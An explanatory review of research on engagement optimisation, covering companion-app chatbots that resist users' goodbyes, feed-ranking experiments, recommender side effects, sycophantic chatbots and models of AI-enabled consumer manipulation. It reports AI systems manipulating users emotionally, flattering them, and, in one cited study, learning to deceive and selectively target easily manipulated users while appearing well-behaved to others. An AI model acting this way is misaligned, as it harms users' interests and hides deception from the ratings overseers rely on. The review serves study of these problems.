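People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, as they would to a person. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found explicit farewells in 11.5 to 23.2% of conversations across three chat datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A goodbye is useful to a company that earns more when people stay, because it signals that they are about to leave.

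To find out how companion apps respond, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then sent a line such as "It's time for me to head out." They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps, 1,200 farewells in all, and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
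| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3% |

The tactics' shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, used none.

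The headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, or 374 of 1,000 replies. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%. The newer version doesn't explain the change, and its closing discussion still says "nearly half". The abstract refers to "real farewells", but only the apps' side of the conversations was real.

Flourish, a wellness app, was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. One app isn't enough to establish why it differed, and advertising alone doesn't explain the differences among the others, since Chai carries advertisements and had the lowest rate of the five. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open whether developers instructed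 the models to use these tactics or the models learned them in training. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so they may be responsible for some of the clingy behaviour.

#### What the replies did to users

In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, then chose one of three farewells to send. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit (all except ignoring the goodbye). Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read an exchange from an invented app that included one of these replies, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

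| Reply to the goodbye | Further seconds | Further messages | Intention to quit the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The widely quoted "fourteenfold" increase is a rise from 0.23 messages to 3.60, or about 3.4 more messages and 82 more seconds.

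Much of this extra use came from people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. Participants repeated that they were leaving in 75% of the 250, and were polite about it in 43%. The chatbot asked one person "Don't I matter to you at all?", and that person kept reassuring it after saying they were leaving. A platform that counts messages would record all of this as engagement.

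Statistical analysis linked the effect of "before you go" to curiosity. The other tactics made people angry, which led them to write more but not to stay longer. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, "before you go" raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it didn't need an established relationship.

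The neutral reply probably makes the tactics look stronger than they are. It wished people a calm and peaceful day, which leaves nothing to answer, whereas "one more thing" would invite a reply even without any manipulation. No group received a harmless unfinished remark, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from leaving a question open. Participants were also paid to chat and told when to say goodbye, which may have inflated the effect further. On the other hand, the tactics may work better on real users of companion apps, since most have known their chatbot for longer than fifteen minutes and some are lonely.

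#### The tactic that costs the company least

Restraint, neglect and pressure raised people's intention to quit the app and to warn others about it. "Before you go" kept people longest and raised neither intention, although they still rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Participants were reacting to a short exchange with an imaginary app, and nobody had the chance to quit a real one. If people react the same way to real apps, their disapproval would discourage companies from using the three cruder tactics but not the most effective one.

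In Harvard's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advises companies that earn money from engagement to reconsider these tactics, or to consider "maybe only using some of them". This is sound advice for protecting a brand, but it would do less for users who stay online later than they intended.

Users have some defence. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a talk De Freitas gave in April, curiosity is less likely to make people stay once they perceive manipulative intent. This fits the persuasion knowledge model.

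### Ranking posts by clicks or by what users say they want

In April 2023, Twitter's system ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a post or stay on it for two minutes. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a list of recent posts from accounts they follow.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people prefer the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picks for them. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the ranking had picked for each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The users saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

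Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the plain list, about the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. Among political tweets, they preferred the plain list by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement ranking also picked angrier tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political ones, and left readers with a worse opinion of the other political side.

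The researchers then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry, happier and less partisan, but largely because it removed tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without this loss of tweets from the other side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. Nobody used the simulated feed, so its effect on time spent or on satisfaction after a month is unknown.

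A newer study of the same site, now called X, suggests why what users click on differs from what they want to see. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 users about their values, using a standard list of 19, from humility to hedonism. They compared each person's answers with the values expressed in the algorithmic "For You" feed and the "Following" feed. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach "For You" than posts that matched them. People reply to posts that offend them, and the algorithm learns from replies. 404 Media quotes Epstein as saying that this loop was particularly clear among Democratic users.

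One remedy is to let users set the ranking weights. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system in which people choose the values they care about, a language model labels the values in each post, and the software reorders their feed accordingly. Participants could tell the reordered feed from an engagement-ranked one more often than expected by chance. This result does not show whether people are more satisfied after using the reordered feed for some months.

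#### Changing the feed for weeks or months

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects.

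In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest test outside a company. They recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, who installed a browser extension that intercepted their feeds. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, a control group saw the platform's ranking and the rest saw one of five alternatives. One ranked posts higher if they showed compassion or careful reasoning, another also ranked insults and outrage lower, and a third added news from 95 credible sources. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that people in both parties would probably find valuable and the other with posts that contradicted stereotypes of the parties.

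On average, the alternatives cut daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but raised it by 19 seconds on X. Hostility between the parties fell slightly, by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Users' reports of their own experience got slightly worse, by 0.04 standard deviations, and their well-being didn't measurably change.

The result for X is evidence against the assumption that platforms have already found the ranking that keeps people on longest. If outsiders with a browser extension can lengthen visits by promoting calmer posts, some changes that are good for society may not hurt the company's business. But users reported worse experiences mainly with the version that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes, so they didn't necessarily enjoy what the researchers thought was good for public life. None of the five rankings aimed to give people what they said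 they wanted, so the experiment is a poor test of what people prefer on reflection.

The effects are small partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people read social media on their phones. It also changed only the participants' feeds, so authors had no reason to write calmer posts.

### Switching the platform off

Before researchers could easily alter feeds, they studied social media by paying people to stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The users' reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They were less well informed about the news, and they continued to use Facebook less after the experiment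 ended.

That last result is the most informative about engagement because it suggests that some earlier use was a habit people were content to lose. It seems at odds with the large sums users asked for to stay off the site, which a believer in revealed preference would take as proof of how much they valued Facebook.

In a larger follow-up experiment before the 2020 presidential election, Facebook and Instagram users deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram, compared with users who deactivated for only the first week. These small averages combine people who use the sites very differently, such as someone who runs a choir through Facebook and someone who argues on it late at night.

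Deactivation experiments compare using a platform with not using it, so they can't show which part of the platform does harm. They also remove one person while her friends stay, and she may lose touch with them in a way she wouldn't if they had all left. Experiments that alter the ranking test whether the ranking itself does harm, which is the question a company or regulator can act on.

### Advertisements, sales and a sleep reminder

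Firms run far more marketing experiments than academics do, and they usually measure clicks. *The Power of Generative Marketing* (Hartmann, Exner and Domdey, 2025) compared AI-generated advertising images with professional stock photographs. In a field test with more than 173,000 views, the AI-generated banners drew up to 50% more clicks. That figure is for the best AI image, and picking a winner after the test tends to exaggerate how good it is. The test didn't measure sales, so the extra clicks may not have led to any.

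Fang and colleagues tested generative AI in seven parts of a retail platform's business and measured its effect on sales. The effects ranged from none to a 16.3% increase from a chatbot that answered questions before purchase. The gains came mainly from a larger share of visitors buying something.

These experiments compare two versions of a page while treating the system behind it as fixed. A recommender system learns from how people behave during the experiment, and this can reverse the result. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get its users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it showed randomly chosen viewers short videos of celebrities urging them to rest. These viewers' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%, which is about 80 seconds a day for someone who watches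 for an hour. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

If the recommendation system estimates that a user has little interest in celebrities, it rarely shows her any, so she has few chances to prove it wrong. The campaign put celebrities in front of her, and when she watched, the system registered her interest. This explains why it kept serving celebrity videos after the reminders had stopped. A shop could accidentally reveal customers' interests in the same way. If it showed them a film about repairing old phones, it might learn which of them like watching films about phones, and promote the new model to them.

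The researchers see this partly as a correction, in which the system improved its recommendations by detecting a taste it had previously missed. That may be true for some viewers. But the experiment measured use, which rises both when videos hold people's interest longer and when they are harder to stop watching. At three in the morning, the second explanation deserves at least as much weight. Records of when people next opened the app, or a question the following afternoon about how they had slept, would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

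### Chatbots trained to please

Training a chatbot on people's judgements of its answers takes their opinions into account more directly than maximising clicks does. It also teaches the model to agree with users, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call this sycophancy. De Freitas and colleagues mention it as a way chatbots raise short-term satisfaction while possibly distorting users' beliefs.

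The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Its tests before release had looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

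Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattery affects people's willingness to use a model again. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, a flattering model left participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to make up. Participants also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured the intention to return rather than actual repeat use, but companies have an obvious reason to care about that intention. If flattery does bring people back, companies that treat repeat use as a sign of quality could mistake flattery for it.

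In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. Some models learned to deceive, for example by telling a customer that a booking had gone through when it had failed. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

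An average rating would barely reveal that an assistant deceives a few users. Suppose 98 of 100 users rate an honest assistant 4 out of 5, and the other two rate it 2 because it refuses to tell them what they want to hear. The average is 3.96. If the assistant learns to deceive those two and they now give it 5, the average rises to 4.02, which the company would record as a small improvement. The result shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but because simulated users are cruder than real ones, it does not show how often commercial training does.

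Sycophancy also complicates the case for ranking by stated preference. Users give a thumbs-up a few seconds after reading an answer, before acting on it, and might rate the same answer quite differently a week later.

### Short tests, company measures and borrowed data

Most of these experiments end before the effects that matter to users would appear. Participants had at most ten minutes with Jessie after saying goodbye, and Milli and colleagues sampled each feed at a single moment. Stray and colleagues' test was unusually long, at six months, but of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 9,386 stayed long enough and answered enough questions to be included in the analysis, and the final survey drew 3,739 responses. Even six months may be too short for a habit to develop, or for a customer to gradually realise that a service has wasted her time.

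Companies also choose what to record, and an experiment run on a company's own system usually uses the company's measures. The stated aim of the sleep campaign, for example, was rest, but the experiment measured viewing.

Outside researchers have found ways to study feeds without internal access to platforms, but each has limits. A browser extension can change a real person's feed, but only on a computer and only for people willing to install it. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) used AI agents instead of people on X and found that the "For You" feed showed left-leaning accounts 80% more toxic content than the chronological feed did, with no clear difference for right-leaning accounts. Agents can record what a platform shows, but they can't show how it affects the time people spend there or whether people regret that time.

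The third way to run such experiments is to build a feed. Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets anyone write a ranking algorithm that its users can subscribe to. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a feed that recommends academic papers, uses this to prepare randomised comparisons of engagement and satisfaction without needing Bluesky's cooperation. Its subscribers want to read academic papers in their spare time, so they may not behave like people who watch celebrity videos.

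## Consumer welfare: whether AI marketing leaves people better off

A platform can record an extra hour of viewing or an extra sale whether or not the customer gained anything from it. To find out whether she did, researchers need a measure of consumer welfare, meaning how well off consumers are. They use three:

- Economic surplus is the most a person would have paid for something, minus what she did pay.
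- Considered preference is what she wants on reflection, for example whether she would buy the same thing again knowing what she knows now.
- Well-being is how her life is going, which researchers usually measure by asking about her mood or her satisfaction with life.

Suppose an AI shopping assistant recommends a games console and a man buys it for $400. He would have paid up to $550, so his consumer surplus is $150. Three months later he says he wouldn't buy it again, because he had meant to spend the money on driving lessons. But he now plays online with his brother most evenings, and a weekly survey shows that his mood has improved. The purchase left him better off as measured by surplus and well-being, but worse off by his considered preference.

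Each measure has a weakness that matters for AI marketing. Surplus takes the buyer's willingness to pay as given, although the assistant may have raised it. If the man would have paid only $350 before the chat, his surplus based on that amount is minus $50. Considered preference depends on when the researcher asks, and people may report what they think they ought to want. Well-being is the broadest measure and the hardest to use for a single purchase. Even four weeks without Facebook changed it only slightly, so most surveys could not detect the effect of buying one console.

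Economists mostly measure consumer welfare as surplus, because they can estimate it from people's choices. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) studied a nine-year Facebook experiment in which a random group of users saw no advertisements in their news feeds. It measured how much 53,083 users would need to be paid to give up Facebook, using a method that gives people a reason to answer honestly. Users with and without advertisements valued the service about equally. An earlier version (2024) puts the median value at $31.95 a month and the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect at $3.18. Advertisements therefore probably reduce Facebook's value to the typical user by less than a tenth.

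More than half of the researchers worked at Meta, which owns Facebook, and some advertisements still reached the ad-free group. The result measures how much users value Facebook, so it provides little evidence about the things they bought there. A user who took out an expensive loan after seeing an advertisement might still want the same $32 to give up the site.

### Products that look better than they are

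Buyers can lose by all three measures when they misjudge a product. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that can predict such misjudgements. The longer working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), contains the proofs.

A product is "glossy" if it seems better than it is for a while, for instance because of its packaging, exaggerated benefits or costs that arrive later. A useless sleep supplement could be glossy if someone who starts taking it also starts going to bed earlier, sleeps better for some weeks and credits the pills.

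In the model, every product is either good or bad. A good product never produces bad news. A bad one may be glossy at first, and the buyer gets no bad news about it while the gloss lasts. The gloss fades at rate ρ, after which bad news arrives at rate γ and proves that the product is bad. If γ is 2 per month, the buyer waits half a month on average for bad news after the gloss fades.

The platform offers the consumer one product at a time and can keep changing the price. It charges exactly what she expects the product to be worth, so the price rises as she becomes more confident in the product. She knows that some bad products are glossy, but not which ones.

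Without AI, the platform knows no more than the consumer does. It offers the product she thinks most promising until bad news arrives, then moves to the next. With AI, it can tell from the behaviour of similar customers which products will be glossy to her. Only bad products are glossy in the model, so the platform then knows these are bad and can use this knowledge for or against her.

Suppose a good supplement is worth $100 a month to a shopper and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks each has an even chance of being good, so she pays $50. Half of the bad ones are glossy, so a typical set of four contains two good products, one bad glossy one and one bad plain one. If the platform keeps the glossy one away from her, two of the remaining three are good, and she pays $50 for something worth $67 on average. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect. If the platform offers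 her the glossy one, she pays $50 for a product worth nothing to her, which is the manipulation effect.

The platform's choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. A plain product has a one-in-three chance of being bad, and if it is, the consumer will probably find out within weeks. A glossy product is sure to disappoint her eventually, but if its gloss lasts, the platform can first count on months of sales at a rising price. If the gloss fades quickly, the platform gains little from it and steers her to something else.

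A buyer who keeps buying a glossy bad product discovers the truth after 1/ρ + 1/γ on average, the time for the gloss to fade plus the time for bad news to arrive. With γ at 2 per month and the other numbers as above:

| | Gloss fades quickly (ρ = 1) | Gloss lasts (ρ = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time until she finds out | 1.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Chance that she finds out in the first month | 40% | 5% |
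| Average spending before she finds out | $108 | $835 |

In the second case, the pills do nothing, but a buyer who has had no bad news pays $65 a month for them after one month and $78 a month after six.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the platform's extra knowledge benefits both the platform and the buyer when gloss is short-lived, but that when gloss lasts long enough, the buyer loses more than the platform gains. In that case, adding more products to the platform increases the buyer's loss.

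The third result conflicts with the usual view in economics that extra options can't hurt, since people can ignore them. Here, the platform does the choosing. If a quarter of products are glossy, a platform with two products has at least one glossy one 44% of the time, and a platform with ten does 94% of the time. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, an article from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi adds that when a buyer finally sees through one bad product, the platform can switch her to another. The proof requires that the platform already have enough products and that the buyer start with similar opinions of all of them.

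The results suggest that AI recommendations are safest for products like coffee, which people can judge from the first cup. They are most dangerous for supplements, insurance and credit cards with delayed fees, where a customer may need a year to judge what she bought. These are also the products for which it is hardest to check whether trust is justified.

#### Would buyers stay unaware?

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the buyer never learns anything from what the platform offers her. For example, she doesn't ask why it is recommending its second-most-popular supplement. They defend this assumption by arguing that people learned to shop before platforms could predict so much, and that most still don't understand what platforms can do.

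They also describe a fully rational buyer who, in one possible outcome, treats any offer other than the most promising product as a sign of manipulation, so the platform can't use its extra knowledge. She would avoid the $50 loss, but she would also miss the supplement worth $67 for $50. Both the gains and the losses in the model therefore result from the assumption that the buyer is unaware.

Real buyers are probably somewhere in between. Few readers in the e-book experiment noticed the assistant's bias, which supports the assumption, although they used it only once. People who have been misled before may come to discount every recommendation, which protects them a little but also leads them to turn down good advice. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether this kind of manipulation will fade as people adjust to AI.

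The pricing assumption seems at least as doubtful. A shop that raised a loyal customer's price from $50 to $78 would lose her if another shop sold the same pills for $55, so competition might limit the damage. But Makhdoumi thinks competition could make matters worse, because a customer who joins several platforms gives each of them the chance to exploit the same information. The model has only one platform, so it can't settle this.

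### What the customer would have done otherwise

The supplement buyer is misinformed, but people also choose badly when they know better. Anwar and colleagues address this case by distinguishing an item's enrichment from its temptation, and they use the distinction to work out what a recommender should show. Their answer depends on what the person would do if the recommendation did not interest her.

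Take two people who choose by putting 40% of the weight on enrichment and 60% on temptation. One is about to gamble online (enrichment 0, temptation 9), which gives gambling a score of 5.4. The other is about to revise for an exam (enrichment 10, temptation 2), which scores 5.2. A video service can recommend one video to each:

| Video | Enrichment | Temptation | Score | The gambler's enrichment | The student's enrichment |
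| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lecture | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 0 (gambles) | 10 (revises) |
| Popular science | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 2 | 2 |

The lecture is the most enriching video, but it doesn't help the gambler, because he ignores it. Popular science is best for him because it is tempting enough to compete with gambling. The lecture is best for the student because she also ignores it and goes back to her revision. A service that recommends whatever gets the most clicks would show both of them the cat video.

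Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the person will do if she turns it down. In simulations with 1,000 users, this beat recommending by clicks, by ratings, by enrichment alone and by temptation alone. It also did better when the platform had to estimate everything from clicks, ratings and short surveys about how people spend their time elsewhere. Another test used real film ratings but simulated clicks, so nobody has yet tested the method on people making their own choices.

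A shopper can keep her money instead of buying a coat, but a system that ranks only coats leaves out that option. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) suggests two rules for recommending outings that would also apply to shopping. In its example, someone drives across town to a highly rated restaurant and wishes she had gone to the café nearby. Under one rule, the system recommends a place only if the visit is likely enough to be worth the time and money. Under the other, it does so only if she is unlikely to regret missing her best alternative. If no place passes, the system can recommend nothing.

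Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules only on simulated travellers. They argue that researchers can't observe what a person would have experienced without the recommendation, which is true of any one person. They also argue that commercial and ethical concerns stop researchers from withholding recommendations at random on a large scale. This is too pessimistic, because at least two large retailers have run such experiments.

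### Evidence that personalised rankings help

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) analyses an experiment in which a large online retailer showed randomly chosen customers personalised rankings and showed the others a standard list of bestsellers. Customers with personalised rankings looked at more products and bought more.

Higher sales alone do not show that customers are better off, because a retailer could also raise sales by pushing its most profitable goods. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model of how customers search and used it to work out what the ranking system favoured. The system gave some weight to profit, but personalised rankings still raised consumer surplus substantially compared with the bestseller list. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that retailers have a reason to rank for their customers' benefit, because satisfied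 customers come back.

This is good evidence that a profit motive doesn't always cancel out the benefit of personalisation. But the surplus estimate relies on customers' choices to measure what they value, so it would count the sale of a glossy supplement as a gain. Outcomes after the sale are a better test of whether customers are better off.

Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, study personalised rankings at Wayfair, an American furniture retailer. From January 2020 to December 2021, Wayfair showed personalised rankings to some of 9 million customers and bestseller rankings to the rest. Customers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Smaller sellers also got more prominent places on the page under personalisation.

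Fewer returns suggest that people got furniture that suited them better, though one of the two authors works for Wayfair. The experiment took place during the pandemic, when people were buying furniture for unusual reasons, but that was true of both groups, so it can't explain the difference between them. Sofas are relatively easy to judge once delivered, so the results may not carry over to products whose faults take a year to appear.

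#### Does personalisation save effort?

The most common argument for recommendations is that they save people time. Donnelly and colleagues found that personalised rankings made customers search more, which seems to contradict this. People may look further when the products they see are worth looking at, but neither the number of products viewed nor the minutes spent on an app can distinguish this from wasted time.

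Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?*, distinguish three ways recommendations could help customers: showing them products they value more, making the site easier to navigate, and giving them more information. Of these, only easier navigation mainly saves effort.

Korganbekova and Zuber give indirect evidence that the effort of searching affects consumer welfare. They simulated browser limits on the data available to Wayfair and estimated that clearing a shopper's history after seven inactive days would reduce consumer welfare from $25 to $20. Shoppers who find searching hard and those who care most about price would lose most, because they would give up sooner or settle for products they liked less. These figures come from a model of shoppers' behaviour, so they are less certain than the results on returns.

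*Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, by Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, tested targeted advertisements in an experiment with 493 people and 2,370 products. According to Jiang's discussion of the study, the advertised products gave people more surplus than products picked at random but less than products they could find by searching. The advertised products cost 25% more on average than the search results, and the ads were significantly more likely to come from sellers with an F rating. People found the ads relevant mainly when they had already searched for the product, so the ads can't have saved them much searching.

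This experiment supports both the claim that targeting raises consumer surplus and the claim that it lowers it, depending on what targeted ads are compared with. Search results are the better comparison for someone deciding whether to click, since she could search instead.

### Who loses

Personalised pricing, in which a firm uses data about each customer to set individual prices, leaves some customers worse off even when the product is good. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2017) estimated its effects from an experiment in which a large digital firm varied its prices at random. More than 60% of customers would pay less under personalised prices, but total consumer surplus would fall.

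Personalized pricing can make most customers better off while reducing their total surplus. Suppose five customers would pay at most $40, $45, $60, $60 and $120 for a lamp. At a single price of $60, three of them buy, and only the last gains any surplus, $60. If the shop instead charges each customer $5 less than her maximum, all five buy and each gains $5. Four are better off, but total surplus falls from $60 to $25 because the last customer now pays $115.

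Whether that is unfair depends on why she would pay $120. She may be rich, in which case many people would welcome the change, or her only lamp may have broken the night before an exam. The data that predict willingness to pay can reflect need as well as wealth. Dubé and Misra also found that giving the firm finer data did not steadily raise or lower consumer surplus, so simply limiting the data firms can use wouldn't reliably help customers.

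Average surplus can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a recommendation system leaves 990 customers $4 better off and 10 others $300 worse off. The average gain is still about $1 per customer. Surplus also measures welfare in dollars, so it gives little weight to people with little money.

Some people are more exposed to manipulation than others. Young people have less experience of products and sales tactics, so they may take longer to recognize a bad product. Someone who is ill often can't tell whether a remedy works, because many illnesses come and go on their own, so a useless remedy can seem effective for longer. A person in debt may need the money today and repay it over months, so a bad loan looks good at first. The working paper by Acemoglu and colleagues lists credit cards with short-term benefits and delayed costs among its examples, along with beauty advertisements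 that companies time for "prime vulnerability moments".

Lonely people are a harder case. A companion app may improve a lonely man's mood every evening, yet after a year he may wish he had spent those evenings finding friends. Researchers could reach different conclusions about whether the app made him better off, depending on whether they measured his mood in the evening or asked him a year later whether he was glad he had used it.

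These are reasons to expect harm, but few studies have measured it. The experiments on rankings report averages or compare customers by price sensitivity, and none reports separate results for people who are ill, indebted or lonely. Sabour and colleagues excluded vulnerable people from their experiment on harmful financial choices, and the tests of payday-loan advice used simulated borrowers.

Researchers looking for vulnerable users could also study the wrong groups. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 31 million users of Ctrip, a Chinese travel platform. Older people, women and the platform's heaviest users were the most likely to adopt its AI assistant, whereas studies of general AI tools usually find that young men adopt first. A study of shopping assistants that recruited mainly young men would miss many of their users.

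Cutting off data to protect vulnerable people can backfire. In the Wayfair simulations, price-sensitive shoppers lost the most when the rankings got worse without that data. A shop could use the same data either to show a woman on a tight budget the cheap lamp or to work out the most she would pay for it.

### Experiments that could answer the open questions

#### Do people regret purchases months later?

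Most shops accept returns for about a month, so return rates would miss nearly all of the harm in the supplement example with long-lasting gloss. Only 5% of buyers have found out within a month, compared with about 42% after six months and 68% after a year.

A shop could randomly show half of its customers AI recommendations and the other half a bestseller list. After one, six and twelve months, it would offer a full refund to separate random samples of buyers and ask them whether they would buy the product again. This would work like the one-dollar test for e-books, except that buyers would have had time to get to know the product. The timing of regret would help to identify its cause. Regret within days would point to pressure or temptation, while regret that grew over the year would point to gloss. To detect a rise in regret from 10% to 11%, the shop would need answers from about 15,000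 customers in each group, which is few for a large retailer.

#### What happens over years?

Many experiments on AI in shopping measure nothing after the sale. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, for example, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured short-term sales among millions of users. Wayfair's two-year experiment is a better template, and a third group would make it more informative. One group would see bestsellers, one the retailer's usual personalised ranking, and one the same ranking with no weight on profit. Comparing the last two groups would show how much customers lose when the retailer favours its own profit. Researchers should track everyone they assigned, including people who stopped using the site, because otherwise the results would leave out the customers it served worst.

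Short studies can also get the direction of an effect wrong. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) describes how the number of apps in Apple's store fell after the company let iPhone users refuse tracking across apps, then rose above its earlier level. A researcher who stopped during the decline would have reported lasting damage to consumers' choice.

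#### Do platforms favour glossy products?

Researchers outside a platform can study how ranking practices affect what people choose by building their own online shop. A UK government trial used a shop with 432 headphones and earphones, and randomly assigned 8,009 people to eight versions of it. Such a trial can show how a ranking practice would affect choices, but not which practices real platforms use.

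An audit using the platform's own records could directly test the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Auditors could measure a product's gloss as how far its ratings fall between the first week and six months later among the same buyers. They would then compare products that similar customers liked equally at first. If the platform ranked products with larger falls higher, it would be exploiting gloss, whether or not anyone at the company intended it. If it ranked them lower, the platform's knowledge would be helping customers. The auditors would need to ask buyers for the later ratings, because few people review a supplement twice.

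#### What happens to prices when every seller adapts?

Experiments that randomise customers usually miss the effect of personalised rankings on prices, because a seller who changes its price in response charges both groups the same. Theories disagree about whether personalisation raises or lowers prices. According to *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing*, rankings that match each customer's tastes may lead pricing software to charge more, since a lower price does less to move a product up the list. In *Data, Competition, and Digital Platforms*, Bergemann and Bonatti model a platform on which sellers offer better quality at lower unit prices than they do elsewhere, while the platform uses its information to gain bargaining power over the sellers. Kaye (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, also studies personalisation when sellers can adjust their prices.

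A platform could answer the question for its own market by randomly assigning whole product categories to have personalised rankings or not. For example, it could turn them on for kettles and desks and off for toasters and shelves, wait long enough for sellers to respond, and compare prices both on the site and in other shops. A few dozen categories would give only rough estimates, so the platform should swap the two groups halfway through.

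Advertising costs also matter for consumer welfare. Moradi and colleagues argue that merchants may all buy targeted advertisements because their rivals do, even if they would all be better off if none did. In one field experiment they cite, the advertising platform contributed about 4% of the profit an advertisement generated and charged the merchant about 8%. If merchants pass these costs on, customers who never saw an advertisement pay them too.

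#### Do shopping agents serve the buyer?

An agent that worked only for buyers could reverse the platform's advantage. It could collect complaints from thousands of people who bought the supplement a year ago and refuse to buy it, saving the woman in the example about $835. An agent that earned commission could use the same complaints to pick the products whose faults take longest to appear. ProMarket also raises the concern that sellers may come to compete more for access to recommendation systems than on price or quality.

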